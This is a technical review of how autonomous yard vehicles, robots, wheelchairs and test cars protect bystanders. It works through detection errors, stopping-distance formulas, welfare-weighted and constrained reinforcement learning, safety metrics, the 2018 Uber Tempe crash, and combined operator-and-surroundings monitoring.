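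Average precision measures how well the detector ranks real people above false alarms, not the share of people it finds. That share is called *recall*, and Jayawickrama and colleagues stress that missed people are the main risk.

A detector with high average precision can still miss objects. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a camera that watches the floor close to a factory robot for feet and dropped parts. Its average precision was 100%, but it missed 8% of bolts (a recall of 0.92). These figures come from synthetic images. The researchers also tried real images, including one of a foot, but these examples cannot show how often the camera would miss a foot on a real factory floor.

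Field tests can give different results from tests on stored data. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), software that used camera images to detect whether a person was in an orchard vehicle's path did well on test data but less well in the orchard. Another camera method, which outlines each person in the image, worked well. The vehicle's lidar could also detect people up to four metres away by the reflective strips on their high-visibility vests. However, the vehicle might not stop for someone whose vest reflected too little light or who wore no vest.

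Reflective strips can make a person harder for other sensors to detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, tested automatic braking in three small SUVs from 2023, using a mannequin with strips like those on construction workers' clothing. Two of the SUVs hit it, according to the news site GovTech. The study's author, David Kidd, says in Safety + Health Magazine that moving strips help drivers recognize a person but probably confused the cars' sensors. Automatic braking still reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), though the benefit is smaller on dark roads.

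Requiring everyone in the yard to wear a vest could therefore make people safer or put them at more risk, depending on the vehicle's sensors. The company would have to test its vehicle with the clothing people wear there, including at night.

### Predicting where people will go

Once the vehicle has detected someone, it must predict where that person will be by the time it could stop. A common method is the *Kalman filter*, which combines each new measurement with the position predicted from earlier ones. In its simplest form, it assumes that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

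Jayawickrama and colleagues used this method to track people from the crane. The tracker keeps following a person through up to three missed scans, so a brief detector failure does not interrupt the track. To avoid false alarms, it reports a new person only after at least two successful matches. At the three scans per second of the test recordings, this delays the report by at least a third of a second. If a vehicle moves at 2 m/s and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.2 metres in that time.

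The assumption of constant velocity fails when people change their minds. If a lorry driver walking at 1.6 m/s turns round to fetch his keys, one second later he is 3.2 metres from his predicted position.

Designers can allow for such errors by keeping the machine out of a larger area around each person. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Socially-Aware Shared Control Navigation for Assistive Mobile Robots in the Built Environment*, did this for a powered wheelchair. Their software groups nearby lidar points into people, predicts their movement with a Kalman filter, and gives each person an egg-shaped personal space. The space is based on a bell curve whose width depends on walking speed. At 1.2 m/s, the curve's spread is 2.4 metres ahead of the person, 1.6 to each side and 1.2 behind. This suits people who keep walking forwards, but leaves less room for someone who turns round and walks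 back.

### How much distance is enough?

*Speed-and-separation monitoring* slows or stops a machine when a person comes too close for its current speed. The gap has to cover how far both of them move before the machine stops:

$$S = v_p\left(t+\frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v* is the machine's speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. Suppose the yard vehicle carries a heavy load at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Its software reacts in 0.5 seconds, but an operator who first has to notice the person might need 2.5 seconds.

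| Distance covered | Software reacts | Operator reacts |
|---|---|---|
| By the person before braking starts | 0.8 m | 4.0 m |
| By the person during braking | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| By the vehicle before braking starts | 1.0 m | 5.0 m |
| By the vehicle during braking | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Gap needed | 4.4 m | 11.6 m |

Reaction time matters more here than the brakes. Every second of delay adds 3.6 metres to the stopping distance, while even perfect brakes would cut the operator's 11.6-metre stopping distance by only 2.6 metres.

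These distances assume perfect sensors. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that the standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, gives minimum distances that designers must enlarge to suit the perception system and the risks of the site. If the yard vehicle had the crane's possible position error of 65 centimetres and the crane's delay of a third of a second, the gap would grow from 4.4 to about 6.3 metres, which is beyond the five metres within which Jayawickrama and colleagues reported their results.

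A short detection range therefore limits speed. If the vehicle detected people only within four metres, as the orchard lidar did with its vests, its top safe speed would be about 1.8 m/s with the half-second reaction time. If it relied on the operator instead, the person would cover all four metres before the operator braked, so no speed would be safe.

### Adding bystanders' welfare to the reward

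One way to make bystanders count during learning is to reward the machine for how well things go for them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues first consider a machine that finishes its task before other people act. They replace its reward *r*₁ with

$$r'(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\[4pt]\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\displaystyle\sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s'\end{cases}$$

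Each *V* is a possible value function for someone else, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that it is the right one. The sum is the welfare that others can expect in the state *s*′ that the machine leaves behind. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the machine's own reward and other people's welfare. For example, the yard vehicle could lose reward for parking where it blocks the cleaner's door.

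The average in this formula can hide serious harm to one person. The researchers also tried a worst-case version, which replaces the sum with the lowest *V*(*s*′) with nonzero probability. A no-harm version counts min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)), where *s*₀ is the starting state, so the machine loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. In a small simulated world, the machine had to leave a doll for others to play with. With the average, it put the doll near most of them. With the worst case, it minimized the longest walk anyone had to take to reach the doll. With the no-harm version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

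The machine can also give each person a separate weight. In the researchers' garden example, three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and that agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The first agent, which is the learner, always gives itself and the third agent a weight of 1, while its weight for the second agent varies.

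| Weight on the owner | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Takes the longer path |
| 10 | Also builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces the third agent to take the longer path |

Whether the fence is worthwhile depends on the weight given to the owner's loss. If the third agent walks through the garden, that loss counts as 20 points with a weight of 1, which is less than the penalty for the fence. With a weight of 10, it counts as 200 points. Ignoring discounting, the fence becomes worthwhile at a weight between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on the length of the detour. The example also shows that protecting one bystander can inconvenience another.

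For people who are present at the same time, the formula adds their weighted rewards at every step. In another simulated test, two agents needed the same key. The learner lost 1 point by returning it, which saved the other agent 90, so it returned the key once its weight on the other agent's reward exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011. The learner lost 8 more points by letting the other agent go first, which saved that agent 8, so it did this only with a weight above 1. A very small weight can therefore produce considerate behaviour when the learner loses little by it, but larger sacrifices need larger weights.

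All the other agents in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers supplied those agents' rewards. For real pedestrians, somebody would have to rate a fright or a broken leg on the same scale as a late delivery. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic value functions, and warn that different people's rewards may not be comparable. They also note that a machine might avoid finishing its task, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end.

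In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) describe a learner that does not ask other people for their values. It imagines swapping places with the other agent and uses its own experience to estimate how good that position would be. A selfishness setting determines how much this estimate counts. In a simulated room, the only danger to the robot was a cat, so a selfish robot could make itself safer by harming it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly.

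Judging harm to bystanders from the machine's own experience may work when the same things harm both. A heavy vehicle that has bumped into people without being damaged could learn that collisions are harmless to them too. The simulated robot also always knew where the cat was, even when the cat was out of view, and a real machine would not know this.

### Setting limits that no reward can outweigh

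The alternative to pricing harm is to forbid it. *Constrained learning* puts a limit on harm while the policy maximizes its ordinary reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

The cost *c*ₜ could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the most the designer will accept. No amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding *d*. But the limit applies to an average over many runs, so it does not rule out any particular collision. The policy also has to learn to respect the limit, and in the driving experiments by Li and colleagues, a learner with such a limit still had 1,840 violations during training.

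A *control barrier function* works at every step instead. The designer defines a quantity *h* that is zero or more in safe states, such as the distance to a person minus the required gap. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version in which the controller, much like the racing filter, changes the planned command as little as it can while ensuring that no step reduces *h* by more than a set fraction. If the vehicle starts in a safe state and can always meet this condition, it stays safe.

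But the robot may be physically unable to meet the condition. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves when a robot can always obey a single barrier. The robot must be able to accelerate in any direction by at least the amount the barrier relies on plus the most that a person might accelerate towards it. If a robot can manage 2 m/s² and a person 1.5 m/s², the barrier can rely on only 0.5 m/s². The robot would then need one metre to cancel a closing speed of 1 m/s, instead of the 25 centimetres it would need if the barrier could rely on the full 2 m/s². If the person can accelerate as hard as the robot, the barrier has no acceleration to rely on and the guarantee no longer holds.

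A safety limit on the machine's actions is only as reliable as the assumptions about people's behavior used to set it. A limit set on the assumption that pedestrians never run does not protect one who does.

### People the sensors miss

If the yard vehicle's sensors miss a visitor behind a trailer, the software can't calculate her distance for a separation rule, and a welfare term that counts only detected people leaves her out. Raising the weight given to her welfare from 1 to 10 makes no difference while she is undetected.

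A welfare term can still help if the vehicle trains in a simulator that tracks everyone's position, including people the simulated sensors miss. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 somebody steps out from behind the trailer, and the vehicle hits them unless it slows down. Slowing down adds five seconds to the trip, which loses 5 points. If the injury counts as 1,000 points, the expected loss from not slowing is 1 point, so the policy learns to keep its speed. Giving the welfare term a weight of 10 raises that expected loss to 10 points, so the policy learns to slow down. It can learn this without detecting the person, as long as the simulator places people behind trailers about as often as they appear there in reality.

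A hard limit needs an explicit rule for what the sensors cannot see. The simplest rule is to assume that someone may step out of any hidden area. If the trailer hides everything beyond two metres, the separation formula allows a speed of about 0.8 m/s with the half-second reaction time. This rule protects visitors even if they rarely appear, but the vehicle has to slow down at every trailer.

The worst-case version of the welfare reward is just as cautious. It treats any harm with a probability above zero as certain, so a one-in-a-million chance that a visitor is present has the same effect as seeing her. A compromise is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which averages over only the worst share of possible outcomes. The vehicle could predict 100 positions for a pedestrian and require enough distance on average across the worst five. This is less strict than protecting against all 100,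 but somebody still has to choose how many outcomes to include.

### Freezing in a crowd

Strict limits can leave a machine with no acceptable way forward. To pass between two people at 2 m/s, the yard vehicle would need a gap of its own width plus 4.4 metres on each side. At 0.5 m/s it would need its width plus 1.5 metres on each side, so slowing down often solves the problem. But if the people stand a metre apart, the vehicle can only wait. Researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*. The limits can also conflict when several people are nearby, because backing away from one person may bring the vehicle too close to another.

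A welfare reward makes permanent freezing less likely, because waiting also loses points. With the yard's original rewards, the vehicle accepted a collision risk of about 1.8% to avoid a 20-second detour, and would accept up to 5.5% to avoid a one-minute wait. If the designers add the pedestrian's own loss of 1,000 points, with a weight of 10, the acceptable risk for the one-minute wait falls to about 0.5%. The acceptable risk still rises with the length of the wait, so the vehicle would take its greatest risks in the densest crowds, where waits are longest.

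It is hard to tell from published tests when either problem would start. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report how dense the simulated crowd was, or do not test the robot in denser crowds than those used during development. A company that expects thirty people in the yard at shift change would need a test with at least that many people.

An operator can sometimes get a stuck machine moving again by suggesting another route. But if her command can also override the minimum distance the machine keeps from people, she could end the delay by putting bystanders at risk.

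### Tests with powered wheelchairs

Xu and colleagues combined a barrier with shared control in their 2024 wheelchair system. The user's joystick changes the path the planner tries to follow, and the planner treats people's personal space as a barrier. Neither the planner nor the barrier uses reinforcement learning, so tests of the system provide evidence about the barrier but not about how a policy learns when constrained by it.

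The pedestrians were simulated. In one test, five pedestrians crossed the wheelchair's path. In another, a pedestrian and the wheelchair each headed for the other's starting position. In the last, a pedestrian suddenly turned back. The table gives the smallest distance between the wheelchair and a pedestrian.

| Planner | Five people crossing | Head-on | Sudden turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier or personal space | Collision | Collision | Collision |
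| Barrier only | 0.49 m | 0.51 m | 0.29 m |
| Personal space only | 0.89 m | Collision | 0.29 m |
| Both, with shared control | 0.24 m | 0.60 m | 0.33 m |

The barrier prevented collisions in all three tests, with or without personal space. But in the crossing test, the combined system, which was meant to respect personal space, passed closest of all the planners that avoided a collision. The researchers report one distance per test and don't report how much it varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The system did worse in a real indoor space than in simulation.

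In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) then built a real wheelchair and tested it with 21 people without disabilities. Two inflatable figures stood in for pedestrians among eight whiteboards in a narrow corridor. Each participant drove the course twice in each mode.

| Mode | Collisions in 42 runs | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 0.6 |
| Autonomous | 158 | 3.8 |
| Shared control | 18 | 0.4 |

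Shared control led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving, but the difference from manual driving was not significant (*p* = 0.126). Every participant used the driving modes in the same order, with shared control last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Some participants complained that the chair responded late to the joystick, which led them to steer too far.

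The trial provides little evidence about bystanders. The researchers did not report how many collisions involved the figures rather than the whiteboards, and the figures could not move into or out of the chair's path. The chair also did not use the barrier and personal-space method from 2024, which the team planned to add later.

### Working efficiently within a safety limit

Separation rules slow work down, which gives companies a reason to weaken them. Faroni and colleagues looked for a way to recover some of the lost time without changing the rules. In their experiment, a robot arm packed small boxes beside a real operator, with no bystanders. The safety system slowed the arm in steps as the operator came closer, starting at 1.6 metres.

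The arm could choose which of four larger boxes to fill next. The researchers recorded about 90 minutes of work and trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm for each choice. The arm then picked the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. The average time per task fell from 24.7 seconds with random choices to 18.6 seconds. When the arm instead chose the box furthest from the operator, the average was 24.5 seconds, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm got there.

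With this arrangement, learning errors can slow tasks down but don't weaken the protection. In an earlier simulation, in which a humanoid robot stood in for the operator, the researchers deliberately trained the network with safety distances that were 20% too large. Tasks took 19.3 seconds instead of 17.7, but the safety system still slowed the arm at the correct distances.

The yard vehicle could learn in the same way to choose bays that few people are walking past, while a fixed separation rule controlled its speed. But the movements of visitors crossing a yard would be harder to predict than those of the operator in the experiment, who repeated a few known tasks and pressed a button at the start of each one.

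## What do safety measurements show about watching both the operator and the surroundings?

A separation rule protects a visitor only if the vehicle's sensors detect her, and an operator protects her only while watching. If the vehicle monitors both its operator and its surroundings, one protection may still work when the other fails. To find out whether this makes people safer, researchers have to measure harm or something that predicts it, but all the usual measures can be misleading.

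### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Contacts with people or objects | Dangers that ended well by luck |
| Near misses | Events within a chosen limit of a collision | Events that neither people nor sensors noticed |
| Time to collision | Time until contact at the current speeds | People just beside the machine's path |
| Minimum distance | The smallest gap during a run | How fast the machine was moving |
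| Broken limits | Speeds, forces or accelerations above a set value | Harm done within the limits |
| Intervention rate | How often the operator takes over or stops the machine | Dangers the operator missed |

Collisions matter most, but they are rare, so studies often use the other measures instead. Near misses are more common, but they predict collisions only if both have the same causes. For example, a vehicle with excellent brakes might have many near misses and never hit anyone.

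Time to collision is the gap *d* along the machine's path divided by the closing speed *v*:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v}$$

A vehicle two metres from a person and moving towards them at 1 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds, and so does one 20 metres away moving at 10 m/s. If both brake at 2 m/s², the slow one stops within 25 centimetres, while the fast one needs 25 metres and hits the person. Time to collision also doesn't account for people beside the path. When the yard vehicle passes half a metre behind a cleaner at full speed, it is never on course to hit her, so its time to collision never becomes short. The minimum distance shows how close the vehicle came, but it would still be half a metre if the vehicle had passed at walking pace.

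A more attentive driver can still have a shorter time to collision. In *HMIway-env*, Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues simulated distracted drivers on a road with merging traffic. A single policy chose both the driver's manoeuvres and the car's alerts. One driver was cautious and responded to alerts, while the other was less cautious and less responsive. The responsive driver was distracted less often but had the lower minimum time to collision, so the more distracted driver would look safer by that measure alone. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the policy followed the car ahead more closely because it could rely on the responsive driver to react. They did not test that explanation, and the drivers differed in both caution and responsiveness.

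The intervention rate is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the yard vehicle makes 25 dangerous moves in March, and its operator stops 20 of them. In April it again makes 25, but she is tired and stops only 10. The number of dangerous moves that nobody stopped has risen from 5 to 15, but the intervention rate has halved, which looks like progress.

### Whose injuries count

Adding up everyone's injuries can hide a shift of risk from operators to bystanders. Suppose a new policy for a fleet of cars cuts injuries to drivers from eight a year to four, but raises injuries to pedestrians from two to four. The total falls from ten to eight even though pedestrian injuries have doubled. In the yard, the operator sits in an office where the vehicle cannot hit her, so counting her among the people at risk would lower the average risk without making anyone safer.

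The violation counts in the driving experiments have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues counted collisions with vehicles and obstacles together, so hitting a traffic cone counted as much as hitting a car. To measure bystander safety, a study needs to count harm to bystanders separately. It also needs to relate that count to how often the machine met them, because a vehicle that hardly ever meets pedestrians can drive for months without hurting one.

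### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test route in Tempe, Arizona. It was travelling at about 72 km/h with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman began pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

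| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
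| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's path, plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, by which time the car had slowed by only about 3 km/h. The air bags did not deploy and the operator was unhurt, so a record of harm to the people inside the car would have shown no injuries.

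The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds in advance, so a test that counted only detections would have scored the encounter as a success. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It also discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed. As a result, it mostly treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane, rather than walking into the car's path.

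Once the software did predict a collision, a built-in delay kept it from braking hard for the next second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Judging by the recorded speeds, about 22 metres remained at that moment. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to brake immediately at about 8.4 m/s², which was above the software's limit of 7 but below the roughly 9 that the car could manage on that road. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if it could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

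Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard car of the same model also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

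The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

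The operator's record showed no sign of a problem. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera facing her. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The failures of the software and the operator were linked. The software's designers limited its braking because they expected the operator to act, and the operator looked away from a car that usually drove well without her. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails.

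Software combining the two camera views might not have saved the pedestrian. If it had sounded an alert only when the operator was looking away and the car predicted a conflict, it would have stayed silent until 1.5 seconds before impact. An alert after three seconds of looking down, whatever was on the road, would have come 1.5 seconds earlier. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. Uber also returned to two operators per car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and corrected the way its software tracked people. These changes were sensible, but Uber made them together, so later driving could not show how much each one helped.

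### When both miss the same person

An invented calculation for the yard shows what monitoring both sides could achieve. An *encounter* is an occasion when a bystander comes close enough that the vehicle has to respond, and a *miss* is a failure to respond in time, whether or not anyone detected the person. Suppose the machine misses 5% of bystanders. The operator misses 2% when she is attentive and 60% when she is not, and she is inattentive 30% of the time. Her average miss rate is

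$$0.7\times 0.02+0.3\times 0.60=0.194$$

or 19.4%. If her misses and the machine's are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.194 = 0.0097 of encounters, or 9.7 in 1,000.

| Change | Operator misses | Machine misses | Both miss, per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 5% | 9.7 |
| Halve her inattention, to 15% of the time | 10.7% | 5% | 5.4 |
| Halve the machine's misses | 19.4% | 2.5% | 4.9 |
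| Do both | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.7 |

Halving the operator's inattention helps almost as much as halving the machine's misses, because nearly all her misses occur while she is inattentive. Improving her performance while she is attentive would help very little. Even if she missed nobody while attentive, she and the machine would still both fail in 9 of every 1,000 encounters.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the machine and the operator miss bystanders independently. Darkness, for example, affects both cameras and people. Suppose 10% of encounters happen in the dark, where the machine misses 32% of bystanders and the operator misses 60%. Their miss rates in daylight must then be lower to keep both averages unchanged.

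| | In the dark | In daylight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Operator misses | 60% | 14.9% | 19.4% |
| Both miss, per 1,000 encounters | 192 | 3 | 22 |

Both now fail more than twice as often as before, although neither has become worse on average. In general, if the machine's miss rate is *p*, the operator's is *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both fail is

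$$pq+r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

In this example, a correlation of only 0.14 accounts for more than half of all the joint misses.

The correlation also changes which improvements are worthwhile. Almost nine in ten joint misses happen in the dark. Halving the machine's misses in daylight would reduce the total from 22 to about 20.5 per 1,000, while halving them in the dark would reduce it to about 12.3. If the company stopped driving after sunset, the rate would fall to 3 per 1,000 without any new technology.

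Testing the detector and the operator separately would not reveal the problem, because the averages would still be 5% and 19.4%. The company has to record both responses in the same encounters and look for shared causes other than darkness. The Tempe crash happened at night, but the NTSB found that the street lights lit the road well enough, so the operator's reliance on the software probably mattered more than darkness in that crash.

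### Has the operator seen the pedestrian?

In Tempe, the software had been detecting an object for more than five seconds while a camera recorded the operator looking away. Several research groups have tried to combine these two kinds of information while the vehicle is moving. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) notes that the direction of a driver's gaze does not by itself reveal which road user the driver is paying attention to. Its software takes an image of the driver's face, along with the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that a second camera detects on the road, and predicts which of them the driver is looking at, or whether the driver is looking at the background.

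A driver can also be aware of someone they are not currently looking at. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore describes software that estimates how likely the driver is to have looked at each object, and for how long. Another part of the system models how the driver interprets the scene and expects it to develop. The paper's worked examples take as given whether the driver perceived each object, so they do not test how often the estimates are right.

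Researchers can test such estimates by asking the driver. In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021), participants watched driving videos on a wall. The researchers paused the video, removed the road users from the picture and asked about them. They used software to predict the answers from the participant's gaze and from properties of each road user, such as how hard it was to detect. The software also accounted for short-term memory, since people can remember a cyclist they saw a few seconds ago.

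Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving through Eye tracking*, used gaze data to score how well drivers perceived, understood and anticipated a virtual scene. Each score, and their combined score, correlated significantly with driving performance. But skilled drivers may simply both look around well and drive well, so the correlation does not show that a car could prevent accidents by acting on the scores.

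In the yard, such software might detect four pedestrians and estimate that the operator has seen three. The display could then highlight only the fourth, which would distract the operator less than boxes around all four. Such a display would have been useful in Tempe, where the software detected the pedestrian but failed to predict her path. It would not help a visitor whom the sensors miss.

Highlighting someone can also make the operator's gaze harder to interpret. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that prompts its driver to look up from a film because of roadworks ahead. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready", perhaps only to comply with the request. A driver's gaze, understanding and ability to drive recover at different speeds. Similarly, if the yard display draws a box around the cleaner and the operator glances at it, her glance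 shows that she noticed the box, but not that she understood where the cleaner was going.

### Controllers that combine both views

Other studies go further and use information about the driver and the road to change how the car moves. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated car following another on a straight road. A neural network predicts the car's acceleration for the next two seconds from the last three seconds of data, including the throttle and brake settings and the distance to the car ahead. It makes each prediction 30 times with different connections switched off at random, which gives a range of likely values.

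The software then compares the predicted range with a limit of 6 m/s² for both speeding up and braking. If the predicted acceleration at some moment is between 4 and 7 m/s², the margin lies between 6 − 7 = −1 and 6 − 4 = 2. Over the two seconds, it takes the lowest worst-case margin and the lowest best-case margin. If the worst-case margin is low enough, the controller adjusts the throttle and brake.

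With simulated cautious drivers, the monitor gave an average of 1.70 seconds' warning, compared with 0.13 seconds for a version that ignored the uncertainty. The controller reduced the average number of limit violations from 4.88 to 0.51 and increased the average distance to the car ahead from 14.5 to 20 metres, with almost no loss of speed. Results for simulated aggressive drivers were similar.

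The longer following distance is a real benefit, but the count of broken limits is a questionable measure of safety because every hard stop counts as a hazard, even one that saves a pedestrian. The controller never set the brake above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps it stay within the limit but could be fatal if someone stepped into the road. The tests could not show this because they included no pedestrians. The simulated drivers also broke the limit in about 82% of the five-second samples used to develop the monitor. Real drivers brake that hard far less often, so a larger share of the warnings could be false.

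Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, estimate from the steering and pedals how well a driver is responding to an obstacle. Their software learns a safety value *V* like the one in the racing filter, but with the opposite sign, so it is negative while the car can still avoid a collision. *Q* is the value if the car first carries out the driver's command *h* and does everything right afterwards. The driver's "insight" is

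$$I=\frac{Q(x,h)}{V(x)}$$

If *V* is −10 and the driver's command would change it to −3, the insight is 0.3. A perfect command gives 1. The machine's share of the steering, apart from a fixed minimum, is

$$w=(1-s_I)(1-s_A)$$

where *s*ᵢ increases from 0 to 1 with the driver's insight, and *s*ₐ increases as the car gets further from an unavoidable collision. Suppose *s*ₐ is 0.3. If *s*ᵢ is 0.2, the machine's share is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If *s*ᵢ is 0.9, it is only 7%.

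This neatly combines the two views without a camera, but a driver who has not seen the obstacle can look attentive until the car is close to it. For example, at a value of −100, a command that uses up 7 units of the margin still gives an insight of 0.93.

When Zhao and colleagues set the simulated driver's insight to 0.3, their method avoided a collision in 93.4% of runs, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other learning methods. At 0.7, all three methods avoided a collision in every run, so the failures occurred with the drivers who most needed help. In the main design, the machine could steer but not brake, so it could not make up for a driver who failed to slow down.

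The researchers also tested a full-size electric car on a closed road. The most dangerous test began when a crash was almost unavoidable, and they reported one result for each of two drivers. Neither driver had a collision with the new method, but one scraped the obstacle with the comparison method. The obstacle was an oval area rather than a moving person.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a risk score from three warning signs. These are a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. If *r*₁ to *r*₃ measure the signs from 0 to 1 and *w*₁ to *w*₃ are weights that add up to 1, the score is

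$$R=1-(1-w_1r_1)(1-w_2r_2)(1-w_3r_3)$$

With equal weights, the score is about 0.33 for an imminent collision with no other warning sign, and 0.70 when all three signs are at their maximum. The score is therefore not a probability of danger, and a threshold above 0.33 would miss a collision that only one sign revealed.

None of the signs describes the operator, who affects the system only by taking over. When the score is high, the software mixes the policy's action with a protective one, such as extra braking or a lower speed. It learns which protective action to choose partly by counting a choice as successful if the operator doesn't take over within a set time. If she doesn't take over because she is watching her phone, the software still counts the choice as successful.

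In the MetaDrive simulator, this method had about 29 violations during training and completed 85% of its test drives. The earlier method of Huang and colleagues had 29.8 violations and the same completion rate. Results from separate papers are not strictly comparable, but the risk score seems to have made little difference to these measures. The score may be more useful when something interferes with the sensors. When the researchers inserted a false obstacle into the lidar data, the car still completed 80% of its drives.

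### Comparing one view with two

These experiments do not show whether monitoring both the operator and the surroundings is better than monitoring either alone. Dong et al. tested whether including uncertainty helped, while Zhao et al. and Wasif et al. compared whole control methods that differed in several ways.

A direct test would run the same vehicle with no monitoring, with operator monitoring only, with monitoring of the surroundings only, and with both. Each version would face the same encounters, some in the dark, and the researchers would count harm to operators and bystanders separately. They would also have to keep the number of alerts similar across versions. Otherwise, the combined version might do better because it sounded more warnings, or worse because its operator had learned to ignore them.

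Feng calls for a related comparison between a system that chooses both what to say to the driver and how to drive, and one that makes the two choices separately. Both would have the same sensors and the same amount of time. Feng also wants researchers to report how often a system wrongly classifies a driver as ready, since a good average can hide these errors.

### How many safe encounters are enough?

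Suppose the yard vehicle completes *n* encounters without harming anyone. If the true probability of harm in each encounter is *p*, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

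The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 encounters without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It may be much lower, but 1,000 encounters are too few to establish that.

The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still applies. The two runs without a collision in the most dangerous test by Zhao and colleagues are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 78%.

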